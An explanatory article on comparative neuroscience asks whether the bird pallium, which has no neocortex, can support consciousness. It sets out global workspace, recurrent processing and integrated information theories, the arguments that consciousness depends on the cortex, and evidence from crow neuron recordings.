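# Can bird brains support consciousness? The bird pallium, the mammalian neocortex and the limits set by flight

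## What is being asked, and how a bird's brain is built

Whether birds have conscious experience is a question for comparative neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. Most of what researchers know about the brain's role in consciousness comes from humans and monkeys and centres on the neocortex, the six-layered sheet of cells that makes up most of the outer part of a mammal's forebrain. Birds have no neocortex. Their forebrains consist largely of clusters of cells, and their brains are small. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) give brain volumes of 14.5 cubic centimetres for a raven, 7.3 for a New Caledonian crow, 5.2 for a jackdaw and 368 for a chimpanzee. Brain tissue is slightly denser than water, so a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams.

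Many scientists nevertheless count birds among the conscious animals. In 2012 the signatories of the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness held that all mammals and birds have nervous systems complex enough to support conscious experience. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) treats the declaration as expressing a scientific consensus. A second declaration followed in 2024. In *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews describes drafting it with Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and 39 other scholars. Its signatories see "strong scientific support" for ascribing conscious experience to birds and mammals, and at least a "realistic possibility" of it in fishes, reptiles and insects. After 480 researchers had signed, a critic in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, called this a "broad overstatement".

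The views of animal behaviour researchers are harder to interpret. In *Animal emotions and consciousness*, Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 of them, and 61 per cent ascribed consciousness to most or all birds, compared with 92 per cent for non-human primates and 73 per cent for other mammals. Respondents chose to take part, so the sample probably overrepresents people already interested in the subject. The questionnaire defined consciousness as an animal's awareness of its own existence, which is not what the New York signatories meant, so a researcher could consistently sign the declaration and answer "no" in the survey.

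### Three questions under one word

Most of the dispute over birds concerns felt experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (Fitch, Allen and Roskies, 2025) describes it as the subjective, "what it's like" quality of waking life, such as the redness of red or the painfulness of pain. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like to be a bat, and *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* takes up the same question for corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays. An animal can have phenomenal consciousness without reasoning, speaking or knowing that it exists, for example if it feels cold and nothing else.

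Access consciousness is the availability of information to many of an animal's faculties at once, so that the animal can remember it, reason with it, act on it and, if it has language, talk about it. A bird cannot talk, but an experimenter can train it to report what it sees in another way. Fitch and colleagues describe how this works in monkeys. A monkey learns to hold down a button whenever it sees a face, and the experimenter then shows a face to one eye and a house to the other. The monkey alternately presses and releases the button, although the pictures stay the same. People in the same situation say that what they see flips between the face and the house. Neuroscientists look for brain activity that changes with the report while the stimulus stays fixed, and call it a neural correlate of consciousness. The neuroscientist Andreas Nieder and his colleagues have recorded neurons with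 this kind of activity in crows. Nieder (2021), in *Consciousness without cortex*, uses the term sensory consciousness, which he defines as awareness of subjective experiences together with the ability to report them. This definition combines feeling with access, so a critic could accept that the crow has access and still doubt that it feels anything.

Self-awareness is a separate question. Researchers use the word for anything from an animal's bare sense of its own body to a full concept of itself, and they agree on little about what it requires. In the usual test, the experimenter marks a part of the animal's body that it can see only in a mirror and watches whether it reaches for the mark. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, count only magpies and Indian house crows as corvids that clearly did so, and they note a challenge to the magpie result. Many other corvids failed,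 but failure is weak evidence of anything. *Conscious birds* cites a study in which only 2 of 82 Kenyan children between 18 and 72 months old passed, which does not suggest that the other 80 had no experiences.

How much we can learn about feeling from evidence of access depends on an unsettled dispute over how the two are related. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, use "consciousness" to mean access unless they specify otherwise, and regard pure experience, without any further processing of information, as hypothetical. They also cite the suggestion that the wide availability of information simply is what people experience as being conscious. If so, an experiment that shows a crow has access to a percept also shows that the crow experiences it. But if feeling can occur without access, a bird might feel a good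 deal that no test of report would detect. And if access can occur without feeling, a crow might report stimuli without experiencing any of them. Fitch and colleagues leave open whether phenomenal and access consciousness are two things or two aspects of one.

All of this concerns the content of experience at a given moment. Researchers also speak of the level of consciousness, meaning whether the animal is awake, drowsy, asleep or in a coma. Level and content are hard to separate completely, but an experiment on sleeping birds is mainly about level, while an experiment on what an alert crow sees is mainly about content.

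### What three theories require of a brain

Nobody can observe a bird's experience directly, so researchers ask whether a bird's brain meets the conditions of theories of consciousness developed for humans and monkeys. The literature on birds relies mostly on three of these theories.

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory as a psychological theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Jean-Pierre Changeux gave it a neural form ten years later. The theory holds that the brain contains many local processors, specialised for jobs such as vision, movement or memory, which work unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long axons picks it up and broadcasts it to all the other processors. Zacks and Jablonka (2023), in *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, argue that experience is unified and serial because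 this network has limited capacity. Mashour and colleagues describe entry into the workspace as an "ignition": a weak stimulus causes a wave of activity that dies away, while a strong enough one sets off a sudden burst that amplifies and sustains itself. In humans, brain activity on trials where the person sees a stimulus diverges from activity on trials where the person misses it about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus appears. A brain with a workspace therefore needs specialised processors, a core of hubs that connect in both directions with the processors and with one another, and enough feedback for ignition. In primates the best-known hub is the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The original model also gives a leading role to large pyramidal cells in the second and third layers of the neocortex, and birds lack those layers. The case for a workspace in birds therefore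 depends heavily on whether the theory requires this arrangement or whether it is only how mammals meet the theory's requirements.

Recurrent processing theory, developed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, has less demanding requirements for consciousness. In Lamme's (2006) account, when a new image reaches the retina, signals pass up through the successive levels of the visual cortex at about 10 milliseconds a level. This forward sweep can activate high areas as well as low ones while the person sees nothing. Experience begins when the higher areas send signals back to the lower ones and the two start to interact. Maldarelli and Güntürkün call the stage when these loops stay within the sensory areas "seeing", and the stage when they extend to prefrontal areas and the subject can report what it sees "knowing". On this theory, a brain needs a sensory pathway with connections running both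 ways, and neurons that use those connections during perception, but it doesn't need anything like a prefrontal cortex for bare experience.

Proponents of integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi originated, start with the features of experience itself and ask what kind of physical system could have them. They conclude that the parts of such a system must constrain one another so thoroughly that the whole generates more information than the parts would on their own. They write the amount as Φ (the Greek letter phi) and equate it with the amount of consciousness. They hold that the pattern of causal relations determines what the experience is like. Consciousness is therefore defined by the system's architecture, not by behaviour or report. The proponents expect the highest Φ in the back part of the human cortex, where they see a grid-like arrangement of neurons, and very little in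 the cerebellum, which has a modular arrangement. Φ is too hard to calculate for a whole brain, so researchers use a stand-in called the perturbational complexity index, which they obtain by stimulating the brain with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex the response is. As of late 2025, researchers had made comparable measurements in rodents but not in birds.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint test of two of these theories in humans. Proponents of both agreed beforehand on where their predictions differed, and neutral teams then recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another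 when it vanished, but the teams mostly failed to find the second burst. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay in synchrony for as long as the picture was there, but the teams found no such lasting synchrony. Each side got other predictions right. A match between a bird's brain and either theory is therefore only as strong as the evidence for that theory in people, which is so far mixed.

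### The forebrain of a mammal and of a bird

The forebrains of mammals and birds grow from the same embryonic plan. The front end of the embryo's brain swells into two hemispheres. The upper part of their wall is called the pallium, and the lower part the subpallium. The subpallium gives rise to the basal ganglia, groups of neurons that help an animal select and learn movements, and these look fairly similar in birds and mammals. The large differences arise in the pallium. Nieder divides the embryonic pallium into four zones (medial, dorsal, lateral and ventral), and birds and mammals have expanded different zones.

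In mammals the dorsal zone outgrows its neighbours and becomes the neocortex. Its six layers run parallel to the surface of the brain, and its main output neurons, the pyramidal cells, send long branches up through them. Neurons above and below one another form a chain. Some receive signals from the thalamus, a relay station beneath the hemispheres, others integrate those signals, and others send the result out. Neuroscientists call this chain the canonical circuit, and it repeats across the whole neocortex. Some areas of the neocortex deal with a single sense and others with movement. The association areas between them combine information from several sources and have grown especially large in primates. Mammals rely on one of these areas, the prefrontal cortex, to keep information in mind for a few seconds, follow a rule and hold back a response.

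In birds the dorsal zone becomes the hyperpallium, the uppermost region of the hemisphere and part of a bulge called the Wulst (German for "bulge"). By embryonic origin it is the closest thing a bird has to a neocortex. Most of the bird's forebrain, however, comes from the ventral zone, which forms the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a long ridge that pushes into the hemisphere's fluid-filled cavity, or ventricle. The DVR has no obvious counterpart in a mammal's brain. Nieder lists the hyperpallium among the divisions of the ridge, whereas *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* follows the more usual account and derives the hyperpallium from the dorsal zone.

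Anatomists divide the ridge into regions with different jobs. The entopallium receives visual input. The nidopallium, which surrounds it, processes that input further, and the mesopallium, above it, integrates the input with other information. The arcopallium sends the output to motor centres below the pallium. This description is simplified, since the regions exchange signals constantly, but it is accurate enough to trace a signal through the ridge.

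The part of the nidopallium that gets the most attention is the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), which lies at the back and towards the side. Older papers call it the caudolateral neostriatum, because anatomists once took most of the ridge for basal ganglia. It receives information that the sensory areas have already processed and projects to premotor and motor regions. Birds depend on it for much the same tasks that monkeys depend on the prefrontal cortex for, and Nieder and his colleagues made their crow recordings there. The NCL resembles the prefrontal cortex in function and connections, but its structure looks nothing like cortex. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe a layered, cortex-like arrangement in the sensory areas of the bird pallium but a clustered one in the NCL.

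### From a pigeon's eye to its forebrain

When a pigeon looks at a grain of corn just in front of its beak, the retina sends signals to the optic tectum, a midbrain structure on the opposite side of the head. *Integrating brain, behavior, and phylogeny to understand the evolution of sensory systems* reports that the tectum receives more than 90 per cent of the retina's projections. The tectum has 15 layers, and *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* traces the signal through them. Neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points in space, forming a detailed map of the visual field. Deeper neurons respond to larger patches and more complicated patterns. Cells in layer 13 then project to the nucleus rotundus, in the thalamus, which sorts signals by feature instead of position, with separate parts for form, colour, movement across the field and objects that loom towards the bird.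 The signal then enters the pallium at the entopallium, where form and colour remain partly separate from motion.

The nidopallium and mesopallium around the entopallium carry the signal further. Some of it reaches the NCL, and it can travel through the arcopallium to the motor centres that make the bird peck. *Connectivity between nidopallium caudolateral and visual pathways in color perception* reviews experiments in which William Hodos and others destroyed the rotundus or the entopallium. The birds then had trouble telling apart patterns, brightnesses and colours. These experiments measured discrimination, so they do not show what, if anything, the birds still experienced.

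When a monkey looks at the same grain, most of the signal for detailed vision skips the midbrain. It goes from the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus of the thalamus, then to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. From there it passes through a series of visual areas, the ventral stream, to the inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects regardless of angle or lighting. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees, and the Ground Below My Beak* notes that in both the pigeon's pathway and the monkey's, neurons at each successive stage respond to a larger patch of the visual field and to more complex stimuli.

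Both kinds of animal in fact have both roads. Mammals keep a midbrain route through the superior colliculus, their version of the tectum, and birds have a direct route through the thalamus to the Wulst. *Glutamatergic pathways in the brains of turtles* matches the stations in this way:

| Route from the retina | In a bird | In a mammal |
|---|---|---|
| By way of the midbrain | Optic tectum, nucleus rotundus, entopallium | Superior colliculus, pulvinar and a neighbouring thalamic nucleus, visual cortex beyond the primary area |
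| Straight to the thalamus | Dorsolateral thalamus, Wulst | Lateral geniculate nucleus, primary visual cortex |

The midbrain route handles most detailed vision in birds with eyes on the sides of the head, such as pigeons, whereas the thalamic route does so in mammals. Owls, which hunt with both eyes on the prey, use the Wulst more than pigeons do.

This makes it hard to choose which part of a bird's brain to compare with the human visual cortex. *Neurons in the pigeon visual network discriminate between faces* calls the Wulst "possibly homologous" with the primary visual cortex, so by ancestry it is the natural place to look for a counterpart to human conscious vision. But a pigeon inspecting a grain of corn relies mainly on the entopallium and its neighbours. These lie in the ridge, and anatomists still disagree about how the ridge is related to the neocortex.

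### The last common ancestor

The lineages leading to birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago, by the estimate Nieder uses. Their last common ancestor resembled a reptile and had a pallium, but it had neither a neocortex nor the large, elaborate ridge of a modern crow.

Any similarity between the two kinds of brain is therefore either homologous, meaning that both lineages inherited it from that ancestor, or convergent, meaning that each evolved it separately. The answer can depend on how one describes the feature. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs, because the common ancestor had forelimbs, but convergent as wings, because it could not fly. If that ancestor was already conscious, living reptiles, which also descend from it, probably are too. If it was not, and birds are conscious, then consciousness evolved at least twice. Nieder prefers the second account because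 nobody has unequivocally demonstrated behavioural signs of consciousness in reptiles.

### The argument in steps

The case that a bird's brain can support consciousness, laid out so that each step can fail separately, goes as follows.

1. Consciousness depends on how neurons connect and interact. A brain does not need one particular tissue, such as a six-layered sheet, in order to have it. Scientists who tie consciousness to the neocortex reject this step, and for them the rest of the argument never starts.
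2. The organisation that consciousness does need is one that theorists have described in mammals. They disagree about which: two-way traffic between levels of sensory processing, a set of hubs that broadcast information widely, or a web of neurons with a high degree of mutual influence.
3. The bird pallium has that organisation. Maldarelli and Güntürkün judge that it mostly meets the requirements of the global workspace and recurrent processing theories, and that evidence for integrated information theory's requirements is still missing.
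4. Flight keeps a bird's brain light, but not too small or too poorly supplied with energy to run such an organisation. *Bird brains* links the weight limit to small and densely packed neurons, which would let a light brain hold a great many of them. None of the three theories comes with an agreed minimum number, so "enough" can only mean something like the number in mammals that people already regard as conscious.
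5. A bird's brain can therefore support consciousness. Whether birds actually are conscious is a further claim, and it needs evidence from living birds: what their neurons do when they detect a faint light, what happens in their brains when they sleep, and how they behave.

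## The case that consciousness needs a neocortex

Some scientists reject the first step of that argument and hold that consciousness depends on the neocortex, or on something only a neocortex provides. They point first to people who have lost part of their neocortex.

### What people lose with their visual cortex

An injury that destroys the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain leaves people blind in the opposite half of the visual field, though their eyes are usually undamaged. Some of them can still respond to things in the blind half. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits the first demonstration to Pöppel, Held and Frost, whose patients insisted that they saw nothing there but could point to a stimulus when told to guess where it was. The psychologist Larry Weiskrantz named the condition blindsight. *A little history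 goes a long way* describes how he also gave patients what he called commentary keys, which they pressed after each guess to indicate whether they had seen anything. The keys let him measure how well patients responded to a stimulus separately from whether they reported experiencing it.

Blindsight also occurs in people who have had a whole hemisphere removed. *Have I Been Touched?* therefore rejects the idea that blindsight relies on a few surviving patches of visual cortex whose activity is too weak to produce experience.

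Blindsight makes it harder to infer experience from skilled behaviour. People with blindsight can grasp objects, avoid obstacles, judge the direction of movement and tell facial expressions apart without reporting that they see any of these things. *Implicit Selective Attention* attributes these abilities at least partly to the route from the superior colliculus to the pulvinar, because blocking this route impairs their remaining vision. Pigeons get most of their detailed vision through the corresponding route in birds, which runs through the tectum and nucleus rotundus. A sceptic can therefore suggest that a pigeon finds grain the way a blindsight patient finds a light, without any experience of seeing it.

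It would not be a close match, since patients generally respond only when an experimenter makes them guess, whereas a pigeon pecks without prompting. The pigeon's route also continues into a large, undamaged pallium. But the suggestion is hard to refute by watching the bird. Researchers have the same trouble with monkeys. Macaques without a primary visual cortex still reach for things and move their eyes towards them, but as *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* points out, they cannot explicitly deny having seen them.

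Losing sight after an injury doesn't by itself show that visual experience arises in the injured area. Cutting the optic nerve also causes blindness, and nobody thinks visual experience arises there. Recordings from undamaged brains give more direct evidence about the cortex. *Apical amplification* (Marvan, Polák and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies in which stimuli that people don't notice activate some of the same sensory areas as stimuli they do notice, but typically more weakly. This difference can appear even when the stimulus stays the same, as in experiments that show each eye a different picture.

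Other parts of the brain, even very large ones, do not have this relationship to experience. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, point to the cerebellum, which holds 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons. People who lose nearly all of it walk unsteadily and slur their speech, but do not complain that their consciousness has diminished. So having many neurons is not enough, and the cortex seems to contribute something that the cerebellum lacks. Tononi and Koch caution that some of the cortical activity that accompanies a conscious percept may only prepare for it or belong to the act of reporting it.

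According to *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood*, people whose visual system was injured in childhood seem to be considerably more aware of things in the blind field than people injured as adults, probably because their brains rewired themselves. Other tissue can evidently take over some of the primary visual cortex's role in awareness. Much of that tissue may be neighbouring cortex, though, so the finding is compatible with the cortical view.

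### Key's list of necessary features

The neuroscientist Brian Key turned this kind of evidence into a test for other vertebrates. In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (2014), he distinguishes the feeling of pain from nociception, the nervous system's unfelt processing of harmful stimuli. People with a completely severed spinal cord still pull a foot away from something harmful, although they feel nothing in that foot. Fish without a forebrain still flee from a net and escape electric shocks. Key concludes that escape behaviour is poor evidence of pain.

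He uses an experiment on rats to argue that pain depends on the forebrain. When researchers injected a dilute irritant into a rat's paw, the rat shook and licked the paw. Rats whose forebrain had been disconnected from the brainstem did the same, so the behaviour alone does not need a forebrain. Morphine reduced the shaking and licking only in the rats with intact connections. Applying morphine directly to certain areas of the cortex also reduced it, as one would expect if the drug dulls a feeling that the cortex helps to produce.

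Key then lists five features that he thinks make the cortex special. He proposes that only animals with these features, "or their functionally analogous counterparts", can have subjective experience. The table sets out his reasons and how he applies them.

| Feature | What Key thinks it contributes | In birds | In fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sensory regions | Separate processing of different kinds of information | Present | Five broad divisions of the pallium, with visual input spread diffusely |
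| Maps of the body or the visual field | Fine discrimination, and perhaps differences in how stimuli feel | Present | No sign of several linked maps in the pallium |
| Layers | Orderly wiring that keeps different inputs apart | Separate regions that act like layers | None in the pallium |
| Columns of connected neurons | Sharper signals, and rapid switching between feedforward and feedback | Column-like units that run across regions | No evidence of them in the relevant part of the pallium |
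| Strong local and long-range links | Binding the parts of a percept together | Present | Lacking between areas of the required kind |

Birds pass Key's test, and he states that they appear to have the neural machinery for phenomenal consciousness. They can pass without a neocortex because the test concerns how a pallium is organised, whatever its ancestry. In birds, Key accepts regions that work like layers in place of actual layers. Fish also lack a neocortex, though many anatomists think that one part of the fish pallium is homologous to it. Key still excludes fish because he thinks that part is organised wrongly.

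Key's treatment of the fish midbrain shows that he gives more weight to connections than to layers. Some fish have layers, column-like modules and separate sensory processing in the midbrain and hindbrain. Key rejects these structures as a source of experience because they lack the local and long-range connections, running forwards and back, that he considers necessary for binding information together. A bird's pallium meets his criteria with substitutes for layers. His most direct human evidence also concerns the need for such connections. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disturb the signals returning to the primary visual cortex from higher areas, they disrupted people's awareness of the stimulus.

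The evidence that consciousness needs layers is weaker. Key cites mice in which researchers deleted a gene that guides the development of the cortex. The layers formed abnormally and the mice had neurological deficits. This shows that a mouse's cortex works badly when its layers are disordered, but not whether the mice felt any less. More generally, Key compiled his list by describing the mammalian cortex, and a description of a brain that has experience will include features that experience doesn't need. To tell which features matter, we would need to know what happens when an animal has only some of them.

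### Neurons that join two streams of signals

A narrower version of the cortical view ties consciousness to one type of cell. In 1899 the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal called the pyramidal neurons of the cortex "psychic cells". *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?* (Suzuki and Aru, 2025) revives the name for the large pyramidal neurons whose cell bodies lie in the fifth layer of the neocortex.

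A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites. In these cells, some dendrites spread out near the cell body, while one long one, the apical dendrite, extends to the surface of the cortex and ends in a tuft. Signals from the senses arrive mainly near the cell body, and the tuft receives mostly feedback from higher areas of the cortex and from the thalamus. If dendrites were simple cables, signals from the tuft would fade before they reached the cell body and hardly affect whether the cell fires.

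But the dendrite can regenerate the signal. When enough inputs arrive on different branches of the tuft, charged calcium surges into the dendrite. This calcium spike starts more easily if the cell body has just fired. It travels down to the cell body, where, according to Marvan and colleagues, it turns one outgoing pulse into a burst of two to four within about 20 milliseconds. They call this apical amplification. The feedback strengthens the cell's response to a feature, such as an edge at a certain angle, without changing which feature the cell signals. On their account, perceptual information stays unconscious until it receives enough of this amplification.

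The main evidence comes from anaesthesia. General anaesthetics abolish consciousness while leaving much of the feedforward signalling in the cortex intact, and it was long unclear how. In an experiment published in 2020, Suzuki and Matthew Larkum used light to activate the tips of the apical dendrites in mice, imitating feedback from higher areas. In awake mice the cell bodies fired rapidly. In anaesthetised mice the signal weakened on its way down the dendrite and produced few or no pulses. ECN Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* reports the same disruption under all three anaesthetics used, which Suzuki and Aru identify as isoflurane, urethane and a mixture of ketamine and xylazine.

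Two other findings make it less likely that the uncoupling is just one of the anaesthetics' many side effects. Suzuki and Aru cite a study in which the dendrites uncoupled from their cell bodies just as the animals lost consciousness, and recoupled as the animals recovered. No other cell type that the researchers examined did this. Something similar seems to happen in natural sleep. During sleep spindles, which are brief bursts of brain waves, the dendrites' activity is synchronised with the waves but the cell bodies' activity is not.

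Those experiments concern the level of consciousness. Marvan and colleagues base their argument about its content on a study of mice that had learned to lick when a whisker moved slightly. Calcium activity in the apical dendrites was higher when a mouse detected the movement than when it missed it. The experimenters could lower the detection threshold by strengthening that activity and raise it by suppressing the activity. This is causal evidence, which is rare in the field, but it establishes only that the dendrites affect detection, because nobody can ask a mouse that licks, or a macaque that reaches for a light, what it felt.

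In *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) use this idea to predict that any processing in the cortex that leaves out the layer 5 pyramidal neurons will be unconscious. In 2020 Aru, Suzuki and Larkum developed the idea into dendritic integration theory. Birds would be a hard case for the theory because they have no layer 5. If the prediction held for every kind of brain, all processing in a bird's pallium might be unconscious unless its neurons had some equivalent of the long dendrite. Only measurements of bird neurons can establish whether they do.

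The prediction as it stands, though, is about the cortex. Marvan and colleagues treat layer 5 cells as one example of neurons with two points of integration, and their account depends on one set of inputs amplifying the response to another without blending into it. This doesn't require a sheet with six layers. A differently shaped cell, or a small group of cells, might do the same. Suzuki and Aru also acknowledge evidence against a major role for the cortex. Cats and rats without a cortex behave almost like intact animals, and surgeons have removed large parts of the cortex from people with epilepsy without ending their consciousness. Suzuki and Aru set that debate aside on the grounds that at least some kinds of consciousness probably involve the cortex.

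### The argument from grids

Supporters of integrated information theory favour the cortex for a separate reason. They think it has the kind of wiring that produces a high Φ, their measure of the amount of consciousness. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) illustrates this with model networks of six units, each either on or off. When the units form three weakly linked pairs, the network splits into three separate systems, each with a low Φ. When each unit copies the one before it in a ring, the six form a single system, but its Φ is only 7.65. When the units have different roles but partly shared inputs and outputs, which the theorists call a specialised lattice, Φ rises to 6,747.

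These networks all have the same number of units, so the difference comes from how the units are connected. The theorists liken the cerebellum to the three weakly linked pairs, and the back of the cortex, with its suspected "pyramids of grids", to the specialised lattice. The anatomical support comes mainly from mice. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe small columns of cells of the same type that form a repeating hexagonal mosaic in layer 5 of the mouse cortex. They also point out that nobody has shown that such a lattice causes consciousness or has yet found one in a bird.

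We can't infer the Φ of a real cortex from a six-unit model, let alone that of a crow's pallium, but the model does show that, within the theory, tissue matters only through its pattern of connections. Under the theory, finding a suitable lattice in the bird pallium would be evidence for bird consciousness, and finding nothing similar after a thorough search would be evidence against it. Tononi and Koch are wary of judging non-mammals by their behaviour, but they write that the theory implies consciousness is probably widespread among animals.

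### From humans to every animal

Even if all of this evidence is sound and no human can see consciously without a working visual cortex, it does not follow that no animal can. Trout take up oxygen through gills, although people need lungs to do it. Injuries to human brains show what is needed in a brain that developed with a cortex. Tononi and Koch accept that the neural correlates of consciousness found in healthy adults may not apply to animals very different from us. Some scientists dispute even the claim about humans, citing children born without most of their cortex.

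The experiments also cannot show whether consciousness needs the neocortical tissue itself or only what that tissue does, and more experiments of the same kind would not settle this. The people, monkeys and rodents studied all have a neocortex, and damage or an anaesthetic that disrupts the tissue also disrupts its function. Separating the two would require studying an animal that does the same things with different tissue, and birds are among the best candidates.

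Defenders have a good answer to the comparison with lungs. We can recognise gills as a substitute because we know that lungs exchange gases. Nobody has established what the cortex does to produce experience, so nobody can be sure of recognising a substitute for it. Defenders can add that the only animals able to describe their experience have a neocortex, and that anyone who attributes experience to a brain without one needs a positive reason. Clever behaviour may not be enough, since Tononi and Koch list things that people seem to do without awareness, including simple arithmetic, typing and adjusting their grip on an object. Complexity is not enough either, since the cerebellum is complex but does not seem to produce experience.

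This answer justifies caution about birds, but not denying that they are conscious. If we don't know how the cortex produces experience, we also don't know that only a cortex can do it. Key also argues that it makes little evolutionary sense for circuits wired for one function to produce feelings as well. He directs this argument at the midbrain and hindbrain of fish, and it has much less force against a bird's pallium, which receives information from the senses, combines it and guides action, much as the neocortex does in a mammal.

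Defenders can also widen the meaning of "cortex". *The conscious crow* discusses two studies from the same 2020 issue of *Science*. In one, Nieder and colleagues recorded neurons in crows whose activity followed what the birds reported seeing, which seems to refute the idea that consciousness requires a cortex. In the other, Stacho and colleagues found a cortex-like arrangement of layers and columns in the sensory areas of the bird pallium. *The conscious crow* therefore does not completely reject the cortex as the computational origin of consciousness. A defender could keep the cortical view by locating a crow's experience in those sensory areas, but would then have to accept that birds have what consciousness needs.

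## The case that birds are conscious without a neocortex

Scientists who think birds are conscious without a neocortex make two different arguments. Most hold that experience arises in the pallium, in birds as in mammals, and that what the pallium does matters more than how its cells are arranged. A smaller group holds that basic experience arises in the brainstem, so the lack of a neocortex is not a good reason to doubt that birds have it. The two groups disagree about many other animals.

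### The comparisons of 2005 and 2006

A few papers in the mid-2000s developed the argument from the pallium. In *Criteria for consciousness in humans and other mammals*, Seth, Baars and Edelman started from people, who can report their experiences accurately. They described the brain activity that accompanies human consciousness as fast, low-amplitude signalling that spreads widely through the thalamus and cortex and changes with what the person is doing. Other mammals have it too. They suggested more than a dozen further properties to look for in other species, but warned that any match would be looser in non-mammals, which lack this system of thalamus and cortex.

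*Identifying hallmarks of consciousness in non-mammalian species*, a 2005 companion paper by Edelman, Baars and Seth, examines birds and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid. Because these animals cannot describe what they experience, the paper proposes other kinds of evidence: brain structures that share an ancestry with the relevant human ones, physiological signs of a conscious state, and behaviour that fits with consciousness. It concludes that there is a strong case for birds and that the case for cephalopods remains open.

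Ann Butler, Paul Manger and colleagues published their own comparison in the same year, and the blog post *Bird brains* quotes it at length. They argued by analogy that birds are probably conscious, because birds show complex cognition and in at least some mammals complex cognition goes together with consciousness. If consciousness has a basis in the brain, they reasoned, the features that birds and mammals share should include the ones that produce it.

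Butler and her colleagues asked whether theories of consciousness developed for mammals could also apply to birds. Francis Crick and Christof Koch gave the main role to higher sensory areas in direct contact with the prefrontal cortex, and especially to cells in the fifth layer that fire in bursts. Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi proposed a "dynamic core" of regions that constantly exchange signals. John Eccles emphasized bundles of pyramidal cells in areas that prepare movement, and Rodney Cotterill emphasized a circuit through sensory areas, motor areas and the thalamus, with fast feedback from the muscles. Butler's group concluded that most such theories could hold for birds, which have counterparts to most of the structures involved.

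That conclusion is more convincing for theories about exchanges between brain regions than for theories about particular cells. *Bird brains* points out that the main neurons of the Wulst are star-shaped and lack the long dendrite of a pyramidal cell. Eccles's dendrite bundles therefore have no obvious equivalent there.

In 2006, Butler and Cotterill noted that birds and mammals both have large brains for their body size and share much of their circuitry, although the neurons of the pallium are arranged very differently. They suggested that higher-level consciousness depends on the pattern of the circuits, not on how the neurons are arranged locally. Reptiles have simpler versions of these circuits, with some components missing, so Butler and Cotterill rated their potential for higher-level consciousness lower.

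*Bird brains* favours the comparative approach but considers it premature. If researchers can't agree on which features of a mammal's brain produce consciousness, they can't tell which of the features it shares with a bird's brain matter. Birds and mammals also have many features in common simply because they inherited them from a shared ancestor, so the paper suggests comparing cats with octopuses instead. The objection about shared ancestry has less force against features that birds and mammals evolved separately, which are the ones Nieder emphasises.

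### Nieder's four properties of the pallium

By 2021, Nieder could cite evidence that earlier papers lacked, from neurons in the NCL whose activity followed what crows reported seeing. He considers two hypotheses: either the neocortex is necessary for experience, which excludes every animal except mammals, or it is one of several structures that can produce experience. He thinks the crow results support the second, because the NCL has no cortex-like layers and grows from a different part of the embryonic pallium than the neocortex does. He then proposes four properties that the bird and mammalian pallia share and that might make them suitable for producing experience.

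The bird pallium and the mammalian neocortex both lie between the senses and the muscles and contain neurons for input, processing and output, so an animal can use what it perceives to pursue a goal. Both also have large association areas, which Nieder thinks allow experience that is abstract and not tied to one sense.

The third property is that signals travel in both directions between levels of processing. Signals returning to earlier stages can keep information active after the stimulus has gone and influence how those stages handle new input. The last property is the overall pattern of connections. In the pallium of both birds and mammals, neurons form specialised groups with dense internal connections, and the groups are linked to one another in a few steps through a core of hubs.

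Nieder says only that these properties may be critical, and some are stronger evidence than others. Lying between the senses and the muscles is weak evidence, because much of the nervous system does, including parts that few people would call conscious. The two-way signalling and the hubs are more distinctive, but they matter chiefly because of their role in recurrent processing theory and global workspace theory. Anyone who doubts those theories has less reason to treat these features as evidence that birds are conscious.

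### The verdict of "Conscious birds"

*Conscious birds* (2025) makes this dependence on theories explicit. Maldarelli and Güntürkün assume that consciousness is a fairly basic process that many animals may share, rather than one that arose late, in humans. They review evidence that birds perceive stimuli consciously and have some self-awareness, then go through the theories one at a time.

| Theory | What birds have | What is still missing |
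|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | Well-connected hubs, including the NCL, and NCL activity that follows a crow's report | Recordings from the rest of the network that compare stimuli the crow sees with stimuli it misses |
| Recurrent processing theory | Connections in both directions within the visual system and the NCL | An experiment that switches the returning signals off and on during perception |
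| Integrated information theory | Sensory areas with layers and columns, which could contain a grid | Evidence of a grid, and any measurement of how complex the brain's response to stimulation is |

They add that the crow recordings fit any of the three theories. Fitch and colleagues say the same of the bird data in their introduction to the journal issue in which the article appeared. The data fit integrated information theory easily, though, because nobody has yet made the measurements that could conflict with it.

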